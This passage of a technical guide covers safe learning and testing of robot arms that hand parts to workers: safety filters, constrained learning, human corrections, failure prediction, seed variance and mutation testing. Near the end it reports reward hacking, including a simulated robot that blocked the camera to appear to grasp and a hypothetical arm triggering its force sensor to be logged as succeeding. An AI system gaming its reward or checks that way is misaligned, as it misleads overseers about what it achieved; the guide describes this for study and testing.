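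Most of the required distance comes from the worker's walking, so reaction and braking time matter most. Each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m. If a heavy casting halves the arm's deceleration to 1 m/s², the arm needs one second to stop and the distance grows to 2.36 m. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s with normal braking, 0.40 m is enough.

The rule can't cover a whole handover. Even when the arm is barely moving, the formula gives a minimum distance of 16 cm, which is how far the worker walks during the reaction time. The rule allows no movement closer than that, yet the arm has to move closer to put a part in somebody's hand. Over the last few centimetres, limits on speed and force protect the worker instead.

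### Overriding the policy only when necessary

The distance rule is a simple safety filter. The policy can move the arm freely while the worker is far enough away, but at the required distance the arm brakes regardless of what the policy commands. Fisac and colleagues developed a general version for any robot whose movements engineers can describe at least approximately.

The developers first define the forbidden states, such as the gripper hitting a hand. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the robot can avoid the forbidden ones indefinitely. An arm that is 20 cm from a hand and approaching at 1 m/s is not yet in a forbidden state, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer avoid hitting the hand.

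To find this set, the method needs a model of how the robot moves:

ẋ = f(x, u, d(x)).

Here x is the state (for example, position and speed), ẋ is how fast it changes, and u is the command. The term d(x) stands for everything the model leaves out, such as friction or a gust of air. Nobody knows d exactly, so the engineers assume a range for it at each state.

The method then treats safety as a game between two players. One chooses commands to keep the robot away from the forbidden states, and the other chooses the worst disturbance within the assumed range. V(x) is the smallest margin that the robot would ever have if it started at x and both players played perfectly. If V(x) is negative, the second player can force a collision. The safe set consists of all states where V(x) is zero or more, and the filter applies this rule:

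- if V(x) > 0, carry out the policy's command
- otherwise, carry out the command that raises V most under the worst disturbance.

The filter overrides the policy only at the boundary of the safe set. If the assumed range for d is right, the robot never leaves the set. This holds for any policy, so developers can use the filter from the start of learning.

Fisac and colleagues tested a safety filter on a quadrotor that had to learn to follow a changing target height without hitting the floor or the ceiling. They set all the learning policy's adjustable numbers to zero and started the quadrotor in mid-air. The policy gave no thrust, so the quadrotor fell. Near the floor the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor ended up hovering just above the ground. For a while the filter repeatedly overrode the policy. After about 40 seconds the policy managed to climb, and after 60 it roughly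 followed the target, all without a crash.

The overrides also slowed the learning. The quadrotor improves its policy by observing the results of that policy's own commands, so it collected no useful data while the filter was in control. A filter that constantly intervenes can therefore spoil an experiment meant to show how a robot learns.

### Letting data update the filter

A wider assumed range for the disturbance d shrinks the safe set, so the filter interrupts the policy more often. A narrower range gives the policy more freedom, but the safety guarantee no longer holds if the real disturbance falls outside it.

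Fisac and colleagues used flight data to narrow the range. The difference between the quadrotor's measured acceleration and the acceleration the model predicted gave a measurement of d at that state. From these measurements, a statistical method called a *Gaussian process* estimated d at every other state, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. The estimates are more certain near states the robot has visited. The researchers took the range that should contain d with 95 percent probability and used it to compute a new safe set.

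In one flight, the first update used only 10 seconds of data and produced a safe set that was too large. The quadrotor didn't crash, because the filter also monitored the assumed range for d. Between updates, it kept calculating the probability that d still lay within that range, and it overrode the policy whenever the probability fell below a threshold. This kept the quadrotor away from the floor until a second update, with 20 seconds of data, produced a more accurate set. The equivalent for the arm would be to slow down when it brakes worse than expected with a casting, without waiting for a new calculation.

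The quadrotor was a convenient test case because the researchers could describe its vertical flight with two numbers, height and speed, and measure both precisely with a motion-capture system. With 100 values for each number, the computer has to work out V for 10,000 states. An arm with seven joints needs at least 14 such numbers, which makes at least 10^28 states. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations scale badly, though they point to ways of splitting up some larger problems. Developers could instead describe the arm by just its distance from the worker and its closing speed, as in the example above, but such a crude description would make the filter step in more often than necessary.

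### When the model and the real robot differ

A filter relies on a model, and so does everything the arm learned in the simulator. In *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, El Mabsout (2022) cites unsafe exploration as one reason researchers train robots in simulation, but warns that the resulting policies may fail on real robots.

Small errors in a simulator can make a robot fail at the real task. To hold a 1 kg part between two fingers, a robot arm must press with at least 9.8/(2μ) newtons per finger, where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and part. If the simulator assumes μ = 0.5, the arm can learn that 10 newtons per finger is enough. Oil on the part might lower μ to 0.2, which raises the required force to 24.5 newtons. The arm would then drop every oily part in the factory, even though it never dropped a part in the simulator.

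Fisac and colleagues tested the effect of such an error in a real flight. They gave the filter a range of ±2 m/s² for d, which comfortably covered the model's errors in normal flight. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor, whose airflow grew stronger as the quadrotor descended. When the model check was active, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the airflow. When the check was off, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even though the filter was still working and its calculations were correct for a room without a fan.

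This result comes from one disturbance in one laboratory, and the check that prevented the crashes gives only a local guarantee, so it might not help with a sudden change. People are also much harder to model accurately than quadrotors. Khan and colleagues make this point about control barrier functions, a related kind of filter that needs precise mathematical models of both the robot and the human.

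Developers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality before anyone stands next to the arm. They run the same checkpoint on the same cases in the simulator and in the fenced cell, and compare forces and stopping distances as well as success rates. Suppose the arm succeeds in 97 percent of handovers in both, but presses with up to 60 newtons in the simulator and up to 130 in the cell. The simulator is then no use for judging whether the arm stays within a force limit, even though the success rates match.

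Sensors can undermine a filter too. If the filter and the policy both rely on the camera above the bench, a reflective glove that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other. A separate distance sensor makes a shared error less likely. The filter also needs a rule for when it can't detect the worker at all. In *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of computer models that track individual workers, Khan, Tumrani and colleagues (2026) require a safe or reduced mode of operation whenever sensing or confidence in the model is insufficient. For the arm, this could mean stopping.

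### Why a limit on the average isn't enough

Instead of putting a filter in front of the policy, developers can build safety into what the robot learns. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learning procedure looks for a policy that will

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ D.

The r's are rewards, the c's are costs, T is the number of steps in a handover, and D is the cost limit. E is the expected value, or the average over many handovers. Because costs are limited separately from rewards, no one has to decide how many completed handovers make up for one bruised hand, as they would in ordinary reinforcement learning.

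The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the expected cost. Suppose a handover has a cost of 1 if the arm presses too hard at any point, and D is 0.01. An arm that presses too hard in one handover out of 100 meets the constraint, but in a shift of 400 handovers it hurts somebody four times. If the cost is instead the number of newtons above the force limit and D is 2, then 99 perfect handovers and one that exceeds the force limit by 200 newtons also meet the constraint.

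*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. At the highest level, the robot always respects the constraint. At the middle level, it respects the constraint at each step with at least a stated probability. At the lowest level, the method only encourages the robot to respect the constraint, for example by limiting expected cost. The middle level can still allow frequent violations. With ten steps a second and a probability of 99.9 percent, a robot arm can break the constraint in an average of 36 steps every hour.

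Training makes this worse because the limit applies to the policy that the learning procedure is looking for, not to the ones it tries along the way. At the start, the procedure doesn't know which actions incur a cost and has to find out from violations. A common method multiplies the cost by a penalty, subtracts the result from the reward, and increases the penalty as long as the average cost is too high. The penalty goes up only after the arm has pressed too hard. If this happens in 10 percent of the first 500 handovers, there are 50 violations. If the next 4,500 handovers all go well, the average over the whole run is exactly 0.01, which is within the limit.

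Constrained learning is still useful where violations hurt nobody, such as in the simulator, and for constraints on things like gripper wear or how pleasant a handover feels. A policy that has learned to avoid the boundary of the safe set will also trigger the filter less often. But constrained learning doesn't replace the filter when a person is within reach.

### Learning with a person at the controls

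A person can also interrupt the robot when it makes a mistake. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns this way on real robot arms. An operator first spends around five minutes steering the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These examples are used to train a neural network that recognises success in the camera images and gives the reward. The operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.

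After that the arm practises by itself while the operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. Half the data in each update comes from the demonstrations and corrections, and the other half from everything the arm has experienced. Corrections are frequent at first and become rare. The operator shouldn't keep steering the arm all the way to success, because the learning procedure then overestimates how good the arm's own actions were.

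For tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller limits the distance between the arm's commanded and actual positions. The controller acts like a spring between the two, so this also limits the force. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a maximum distance of 2 cm, the arm can push with at most about 40 newtons, whatever the policy commands.

Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. The final policies succeeded in every trial, with 100 trials per task but only ten for the complete assembly of a shelf. The task closest to the example, a handover between two robot arms, took 2.5 hours to learn. A policy that learned it by imitation from a similar amount of human help succeeded in only 79 of 100 trials. Corrections made a large difference on some tasks. Without them, even with ten times as many demonstrations, the arm inserted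 a memory card in only 48 percent of trials and never assembled a car dashboard, though it still learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly.

A hundred successes in 100 trials is impressive after a few hours of practice, but an arm that fails one time in 50 would get the same result about 13 percent of the time. A successful policy can also be unsafe. When somebody forced a gripper open during the handover, the policy grasped the object again and carried on. Luo and colleagues count this as robustness, which is reasonable for a handover between two robots. But a worker who pulls a part out of the gripper also forces it open, and a policy that closes it again could catch their fingers.

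Newer systems learn more from each correction. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues, a different group at Tsinghua University, treat an intervention as evidence that the preceding actions were bad. They lower the estimated value of up to ten actions just before the operator took over, and the operator can also mark a state as beyond recovery. The arm can then learn that it was about to drop the casting without dropping it, which partly solves the problem of having to try bad actions. On five tasks, the arm reached 90 percent success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, with final success rates between 91.7 and 100 percent. The method also includes a "human action fence", which keeps what the policy learns close to what people have done in similar situations. The fence doesn't block commands, so it isn't a safety filter.

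In the same experiments, HIL-SERL succeeded in at most 16.7 percent of trials, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier results. It did better in other comparisons. *Res-HIL* (2026), for example, reports that HIL-SERL learned to put a peg in a hole more slowly than a newer method but ended up about as good. The tasks were different, and a training schedule long enough for the faster method may have been too short for HIL-SERL. The published success rates depend a good deal on who adapted the software and how long they trained it.

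All these methods rely on the operator knowing better than the robot, which is often doubtful. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with steering robots supervised a simulated one. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, depending on the case. *ROVE* (2026) deals with humanoid robots, which are harder to steer, and treats corrections as being of mixed quality from the outset. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that supervisors also get tired, react late and cost money.

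A supervisor also has to judge when to step in. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a single trained operator waited until failure was imminent but the robot could still recover. The operator controlled about 15–20 percent of steps early in training and 0–3 percent near the end. Waiting this long is useful in a test because it shows more of what the robot would do, but it is acceptable only when a late reaction might damage an object but would not injure anyone. If a supervisor needs one second to press the stop button, the distance in the earlier example grows from 1.31 m to 3.65 m.

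Some developers have started to automate the corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57 percent fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL on five real tasks, and an 8.6 percent higher average success rate. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), still keeps a human override as an external safety layer. An arm that works beside people still needs a fast, independent filter, whether its teacher is human or automatic.

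### Every override is a test result

A filter that works well makes the policy look better than it is. The quadrotor that started with an empty policy never crashed, so a tester who counted crashes would have given the policy a perfect score. Without the filter, the quadrotor would have fallen from 1.5 metres to the floor in just over half a second.

Developers should log each override by the safety filter as a test result. The entry should include the state, the policy's command, the command the filter carried out instead, the reason for the override and the policy version. With a checkpoint from that moment, developers can load the same situation in the simulator, switch off the filter and see what the arm would have done. The filter then also serves as a partial test oracle.

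The filter sometimes overrides a policy that was not wrong. It is designed for the worst disturbance, so it also stops many movements that would have ended well. In the quadrotor's second flight, it overrode the policy because its own model was poor. If the replay shows a collision, the developers have found a fault in the policy. If it doesn't, the filter may be too cautious or the simulator may be wrong.

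The number of overrides can also be hard to interpret. It may fall because the arm has learned to keep its distance, or because the worker has learned to stay out of its way. If it stays high, the arm may be relying on the filter to stop it. This can happen if the learning procedure stores the policy's original command with the result of the filter's intervention. When the arm rushes toward the worker's hand, the filter stops it gently and the worker takes the part, so the procedure reinforces rushing. Developers can prevent this by storing the command that the arm actually carried out, as HIL-SERL does with human corrections, and by penalizing each override. They can check whether this worked by running the policy with the filter off, against the padded hand in the fenced cell.

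## What can the training record show that the finished robot does not?

By the time a robot arm is ready for the factory, its developers have the policy they want to ship and a long series of earlier versions. The earlier versions are useful to testers because they failed more often, and some of their failures may show where the final policy is still weak.

### What to keep from training

Overrides by the safety filter are one part of the training record. Developers can keep several other things, and each helps with a different question:

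| What to keep | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints | When did the arm start moving faster toward the hand? |
| Seeds | Does the learning procedure usually produce a safe policy, or was this one lucky? |
| Rewards, with each component stored separately | Did the score rise because the arm dropped fewer parts, or because it worked faster? |
| Near misses | Which situations almost went wrong? |
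| Overrides | What would the policy have done without the filter? |
| Corrections | Where did the operator expect trouble? |
| Demonstrations | Did the arm copy a fault from its teacher? |

To record near misses, developers need a number for how close the arm came to failing. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *muPRL*, use a measure they call quality of control. At each moment they calculate how far the system is from each kind of failure, and keep the smallest distance in the trial. If the arm's force limit is 140 newtons and a handover peaks at 133, the margin is 5 percent, but an ordinary test log would show only a pass.

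The demonstrations can explain a fault that tests of the finished policy only reveal. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of imitation-learning policy to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost arm. One, Diffusion Policy, hardly ever started moving. The cause was that the recordings began before the operator moved, typically by 2.8 seconds. After Cowling cut this idle time and retrained the policy, the fault disappeared.

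### Using early failures to find late ones

A good policy fails so rarely that testers have few failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) therefore studied the failures of weaker policies from earlier in the same training run.

The team at the AI company DeepMind used two simulated tasks. In one, a car drove around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a humanoid figure with 21 movable joints started in a random standing pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The typical humanoid policy trained for nearly 300,000 attempts and afterwards fell about once in 110,000. To find a pattern in its falls, the researchers would have had to run the finished policy for much longer than they had trained it.

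They did the following instead:

1. For each training episode, they recorded the starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random variation the policy's actions contained, and whether it failed.
2. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the policy failed very frequently, and trained a neural network on the rest to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition.
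3. They drew 10,000 random starting poses (or 1,000 tracks), ran the final policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until it failed.

The third step takes little time because the network can rate thousands of starting conditions in the time it takes to run one episode. The first two rows of this table show the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five policies per task. The last two rows show the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent reliability.

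| | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid, one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving, failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid, failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor found failures with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing in the driving task and 3,100 times fewer in the humanoid task. Finding one fall took 77 hours of computing time with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, which took another 70 minutes to train. Testers who ran as many random episodes as all of training used would have had about a 7 percent chance of seeing no fall.

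If each handover takes 30 seconds, a real arm could do 33 of them in about 17 minutes. Estimating the failure rate with 15,000 real handovers would take more than five days, and 110,000 would take 38 days without a break. But these results come from simulators, where the researchers could choose any starting condition exactly and falls caused no damage.

### From hard cases to the true failure rate

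Suppose the arm fails once in 100,000 handovers, and the predictor manages to concentrate half of these failures in 1 percent of the starting conditions, such as oily castings with the worker's hand low on the left. Within that 1 percent, the failure rate is

(0.5 × 1/100,000) / 0.01 = 1/2,000.

Testers who try only these conditions will find a failure in about 2,000 handovers instead of 100,000, but they will miss the half of the failures that occur under other conditions.

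The rate of one in 2,000 also exaggerates how dangerous the arm is, because the testers chose difficult cases on purpose. They can correct for this with *importance weighting*. Each failure counts for more or less depending on how often its starting condition occurs in ordinary work, compared with how often the testers chose it:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

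Here n is the number of trials, xᵢ is the starting condition of trial i, and cᵢ is 1 if the arm failed and 0 if it didn't. p(x) is the frequency of condition x in ordinary work, and q(x) is its frequency in the tests. Uesato and colleagues made q(x) proportional to p(x) times the square root of the predicted risk. They proved that this gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are right.

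Say the testers run 40,000 handovers, half in the risky 1 percent and half everywhere else. A failure in the risky part gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and one elsewhere gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. On average they will see 10 failures in the risky part, which contribute 0.2, and 0.1 failures elsewhere, which also contribute 0.2. Dividing the total of 0.4 by 40,000 gives the correct rate of one in 100,000.

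But a test campaign can only record whole failures. In about nine out of ten such campaigns, the arm won't fail outside the risky part at all, and the estimate will be half the true rate. In most of the others, it will fail there once, and the estimate will be more than five times too high. The estimate is therefore right on average but usually too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem for conditions whose risk the predictor underestimates. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing, but random tests are unlikely to find failures this rare.

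A result with no failures is also easy to misread. If the arm completes 6,000 handovers in the risky 1 percent without failing, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate there is below one in 2,000. At that rate, those conditions account for fewer than five failures per million handovers overall, but the test does not measure how often the arm fails in the other 99 percent.

### The last checkpoint isn't always the safest

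Developers can also use the predictor to choose among checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid policies from different points in one training run. Random testing with 500,000 episodes found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The policy chosen by guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

To check the answer, the researchers ran each policy 160,000 times, which took 231 days of processor time. The policies had not become steadily safer during training, and the last one was not a good choice. This makes sense if failures are so rare that the learning procedure hardly ever encounters one and so has little to correct.

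Even ordinary scores can fluctuate late in training. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports how much the score of a single training run varied over its last 20 checkpoints. For two variants of a widely used algorithm, the standard deviation was typically between 5.1 and 21 points, while for the paper's own method it was at most 0.6. With the less stable algorithm, which policy developers get depends partly on when they stop training.

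### How much depends on the seed

A complete record of one training run doesn't show how another run would turn out. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues changed only the random seed and got results so different that comparisons between learning algorithms became unreliable, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

Researchers at Google then proposed ways to measure this. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate the typical spread between runs from the size of the worst results. For the spread they use the interquartile range, the distance between the score that a quarter of runs stay below and the score that three quarters stay below:

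spread across runs = Q₇₅ − Q₂₅.

For the worst results they use the *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)].

X is the final score of a training run, and VaR_α(X) is the cutoff score for the worst fraction α of runs. The formula gives the average score of those runs.

Suppose the developers train the arm with 20 seeds. The middle half of the policies complete between 95 and 98 percent of handovers, a spread of only 3 percentage points. The two worst complete 60 and 70 percent. With α = 0.1, these two policies are the worst tenth, and they average 65 percent. The spread makes the learning procedure look dependable, but the average of the worst tenth shows that one run in ten goes badly wrong. If the manufacturer retrains the arm every month, it should expect a bad result about once a year.

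Chan and colleagues also measure setbacks within a run. The *drawdown* at step T is

R_T − max R_t over all t ≤ T,

where R_t is the score at step t. If the arm completes 97 percent of handovers on Wednesday, its best result so far, and 85 percent on Thursday, the drawdown is −12 points. The workers would experience this setback directly if the arm learned in operation.

The researchers trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated bodies. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equally good, but SAC was more reliable on every measure during training. When the researchers froze the final policies and ran them repeatedly, both algorithms did relatively poorly on reliability. A developer who compared only median scores would have missed both findings.

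In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended discarding the best quarter and the worst quarter of runs and averaging the rest. They also found that some widely cited improvements vanished once they accounted for uncertainty. Averaging the middle half of runs is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it is unsuitable for a safety assessment because it leaves out the worst runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses measures from Chan and colleagues, including the average of the worst outcomes.

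Showing that a change to the learning procedure helps can take many seeds. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the improvement developers want to detect, the usual formula for the number of runs with each version of the procedure is approximately

n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)².

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many training runs, each with a different random seed, it takes to detect an improvement between two versions. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per version, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes about 99. These numbers give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The variation was measured in language models, so robots may need more seeds or fewer. At 2.5 hours per run, as in the HIL-SERL handover task, comparing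 two versions with 99 seeds each would take nearly 500 hours of robot time.

Developers also have to separate differences between seeds from chance differences between trials. Cowling tested each checkpoint twice, with ten trials each time, and the two results differed by two successes on average. Chance alone would produce roughly that difference for a policy that succeeds half the time. So if one seed scores seven out of ten and another scores five, developers have learned almost nothing about which is better.

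Policies trained with different seeds may even behave identically in every situation that testers can check. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained policies on the same examples with different seeds and used a mathematical model of the task to compare their behaviour in every state they could reach. Some behaved identically but depended on different inputs. When the researchers changed the conditions, a combination of these policies could be more reliable than one picked at random. Nobody has a complete model of the worker in a handover, so developers would have to look for such differences by inspecting the content of the policies.

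### Making hard tests from many policies

Gross, Betten and Spieker work at Simula, the institute behind the T-LARGO project. Simula planned to spend 42 months on the project, produce an open test platform and try out its methods on three commercial robots. It also wanted to control what robots learn by having them learn explicit constraints from examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. In *Testing Industrial Robotic Systems*, Gotlieb, Marijan and Spieker show one of those robots, a UR3 arm, in their laboratory set-up for learning robots. They also list the lack of suitable test platforms and of systematic studies on evaluating robot learning as open problems. Their chapter mostly presents ways to generate and schedule tests for industrial robots. These methods are relevant to learning robots too, but they don't test the learning.

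Betten's more recent work makes direct use of the variation between seeds. Most automatic methods search for situations in which one particular policy fails, and these may be no challenge for the next policy. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, look for situations that many policies find difficult. They run each candidate test on m policies and give it the score

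difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail) / m, if at least one policy passes, and 0 otherwise.

If 8 of 10 arm policies drop a casting when the worker reaches from below, that test scores 0.8. If all 10 drop it, the test scores 0, because the task may be impossible, for example if the worker's hand is out of reach.

The researchers also group the tests by how much the policies' responses differ and how confident the policies are, then keep only the hardest test in each group. Without this step, the collection can become one-sided. In one game, a single policy accounted for 91 percent of the passes on the 2,500 hardest tests.

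The experiments used four simplified Atari games, with more than 100 trained policies for each. They used the scores of 15 policies to select tests, then ran those tests on 20 other policies of similar strength. A policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. When the candidate tests came from an existing search method aimed at a single policy, selecting among them with 15 policies raised the average failure rate by about 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on the game. Each additional policy used for selection made the tests harder by a smaller amount, so developers don't need hundreds of policies.

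Requiring at least one policy to pass was important. In 38 to 89 percent of the situations where the single policy had failed, depending on the game, at least one of the selecting policies passed. The researchers suspect that many of the rest were impossible, in which case counting them all as faults would overstate how often the policy was at fault.

For a safety test, though, it is risky to discard every case that all policies fail. The policies learned through the same procedure, often from the same demonstrations, so they may share a weakness. If none of the demonstrations included a left-handed worker, all 10 policies might fail when working with one, and the score would be 0. Developers can have a person steer the arm through each case that every policy failed. If the person succeeds, the test is fair and the training is probably at fault.

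Two earlier papers are related to this approach. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023) describes how to assemble a small test for comparing policies when testers don't know exactly which policies they will compare. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also has links to Simula, deals with finding many different faults instead of many versions of the same one. Betten and colleagues add a use for the policies that developers already train and discard. They haven't yet shown that the approach works for a robot arm, where running 15 policies on thousands of candidate tests would require a good simulator.

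### Planting faults to test the tests

If a test suite finds no faults, the policy may be good or the tests may be weak. *Mutation testing* helps to tell which. Engineers plant faults and count how many the tests detect. In ordinary software, they might change a "greater than" to a "less than". For a learning robot, they can plant the fault in the learning procedure, which then produces a faulty policy, called a mutant.

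Early versions of this technique for neural networks put simple errors into the training data. Gotlieb and colleagues point out that such errors may not resemble the mistakes developers make. Thomas and colleagues therefore started from real mistakes. They reviewed 2,787 items from programming forums and code repositories and identified 48 types of fault in reinforcement learning. From these they derived 15 ways of planting a fault and implemented eight. Examples are stopping training too early, waiting too long before learning starts, and giving too little weight to future rewards.

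The researchers trained ten policies with the normal procedure and ten with each faulty version, using the same seeds so that each faulty policy, or mutant, had a normal counterpart. They ran both on the same kind of tests and used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the one observed would be by chance. They counted a mutant as detected if that probability was below 5 percent and the mutant did worse. They left out faults that made no measurable difference even in the training conditions, and those so severe that almost any test would catch them.

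This standard of detection is fairly strict. If the healthy arm fails 4 of 100 handovers and the mutant fails 12, the probability is around 7 percent and the mutant is not detected, even though it fails three times as often. It would be detected at 14 failures.

To see whether the planted faults could distinguish good tests from bad ones, Thomas and colleagues built a weak and a strong set. For the weak set, they took 200 random starting conditions and kept the 50 in which the healthy policy had stayed furthest from failure. For the strong set, they followed Uesato and colleagues and chose conditions with a failure predictor trained on the record of the faulty run. The table shows the average share of mutants that each set detected:

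| Task and learning algorithm | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Balancing a pole, PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft, PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Landing a spacecraft, DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Parking a car, SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car, TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Controlling a humanoid, SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Controlling a humanoid, TQC | 5% | 10% |

The strong tests did better in every case, often by a wide margin. The researchers call the gap between the two scores, divided by the strong score, the "sensitivity". For the humanoid with SAC it is 100 percent, because the weak tests detected nothing. But the strong tests scored only 17 percent there, and the humanoid is the task most like a real robot. Mutation testing worked as intended here, since it showed that even the strong tests were poor.

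The eight faults are mostly badly chosen settings that make a policy less competent. The researchers left out faults that must be programmed separately for each task, including changes to the reward. Those faults may matter most for an arm that hands parts to people. Developers could remove the penalty for letting go too early, delete every demonstration with gloves, or make the force sensor read 20 percent too low, then train ten policies with each fault in the simulator and check whether the tests for early release, gloves and grip force detect it. If an arm trained without the penalty still passes the test for early release, that test needs to be improved.

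### Failures that no earlier policy had

All the methods that learn from old failures rely on new failures resembling the old ones. Uesato and colleagues say their approach is insufficient if the final policy fails in ways that earlier policies didn't.

This could easily happen with the arm. Its early policies are slow and clumsy, so the record is full of dropped brackets and late releases. The final policy is fast, and the arm may hit the worker on the elbow by reaching the meeting point before they have finished turning around. No earlier policy was quick enough to do this. The predictor would rate the situation as low risk because every slow policy handled it without trouble.

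For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used a type of network that gives higher risk estimates for starting conditions unlike those in its training data. This helps when the situation is new, but not with the elbow, because the worker and the part are in ordinary positions and only the policy's behaviour has changed.

The record can also contain wrong labels. If the arm has learned to trigger the force sensor by pressing parts into the worker's palm, the log wrongly records each of these handovers as a success, and a predictor trained on that log will learn that they are safe. A safety filter also leaves a gap in the record, because it prevents most of the serious failures the predictor could have learned from. Developers can train the predictor on overrides and near misses instead, but it will then miss any accident that happens without one of these warnings.

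Checkpoints offer a partial remedy that doesn't depend on failures. Developers can run old and new policies on the same cases and look for behaviour outside the earlier range, such as a higher speed near the hand or a new path around the worker's body. Such a change may not be a fault, but it shows where the old record is no longer a good guide and testers should try new cases.

### Tests that training has used up

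A test provides independent evidence only as long as the robot hasn't learned from it. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, requires test data to be separate from the data used for learning.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. With the humanoid, this typically found a failure in about 10,000 episodes, down from 110,000. But one of the five policies had learned to handle the particular poses it had practised, so it passed every replayed case and still fell in others. Testers who relied on the replay would have declared it free of faults.

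Using the training record to choose new tests doesn't cause this problem by itself. The humanoid task had about 60 million possible starting poses, so the final policy had probably never encountered the ones that the predictor selected. The problem begins when developers use the results to improve the policy. Once they add the oily castings to the training and the arm passes, they know that it can handle those castings, but they know less than before about how it handles difficult cases in general.

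The same thing can happen without any retraining. Suppose 20 seeds produce 20 policies that each complete 90 percent of handovers, and the developers test each one 100 times and ship the one with the highest score. By luck alone, that score will be about 95 percent. If they test the policy on another 100 handovers, its score will probably drop to around 90. So the score used to choose a policy can't also serve as evidence of how good it is.

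Betten and colleagues intend their reusable tests for early development, where they can reveal common weaknesses before the expensive tests begin. Reuse is harmless there as long as nobody presents the pass rate as evidence of safety. To get that evidence, developers need a second set of cases that the people training the arm never see. Each time they act on a result from this set, they should release the cases involved for training and replace them. They can also measure how much reuse has inflated the pass rate by drawing new cases in the same way as the old ones. If the arm passes 99 percent of the old cases and 93 percent of the new ones, it has partly learned the test.

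## How can developers tell what the robot has learned?

A robot arm can pass tests it has never practised and still have learned something other than what its developers intended. Suppose that throughout training the worker took hold of the part about two seconds after the arm stopped moving. Two rules then fit everything the arm experienced:

- watch the worker's hand, and release the part once the hand has hold of it
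- watch the clock, and release the part two seconds after stopping.

An arm that times its release by the worker's hand and one that times it by the clock both produce smooth handovers and earn the same reward. They behave differently only when the worker is late, in which case the first keeps waiting and the second drops the casting. If the worker is late once in 200 handovers, there is a 61 percent chance that 100 ordinary test handovers will include no late worker. Both arms then get the same score, and the developers can't tell which one they have.

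### Three ways to learn the wrong rule

The classic demonstrations date from 2017 to 2022. They mostly involve games and simulated robots, with networks much smaller than today's.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated reward through behaviour the designers did not want. In 2017 a simulated robot at OpenAI was being trained to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched it on video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual aid for the evaluators, but any reward that depends on one camera or one sensor can have a similar weakness.

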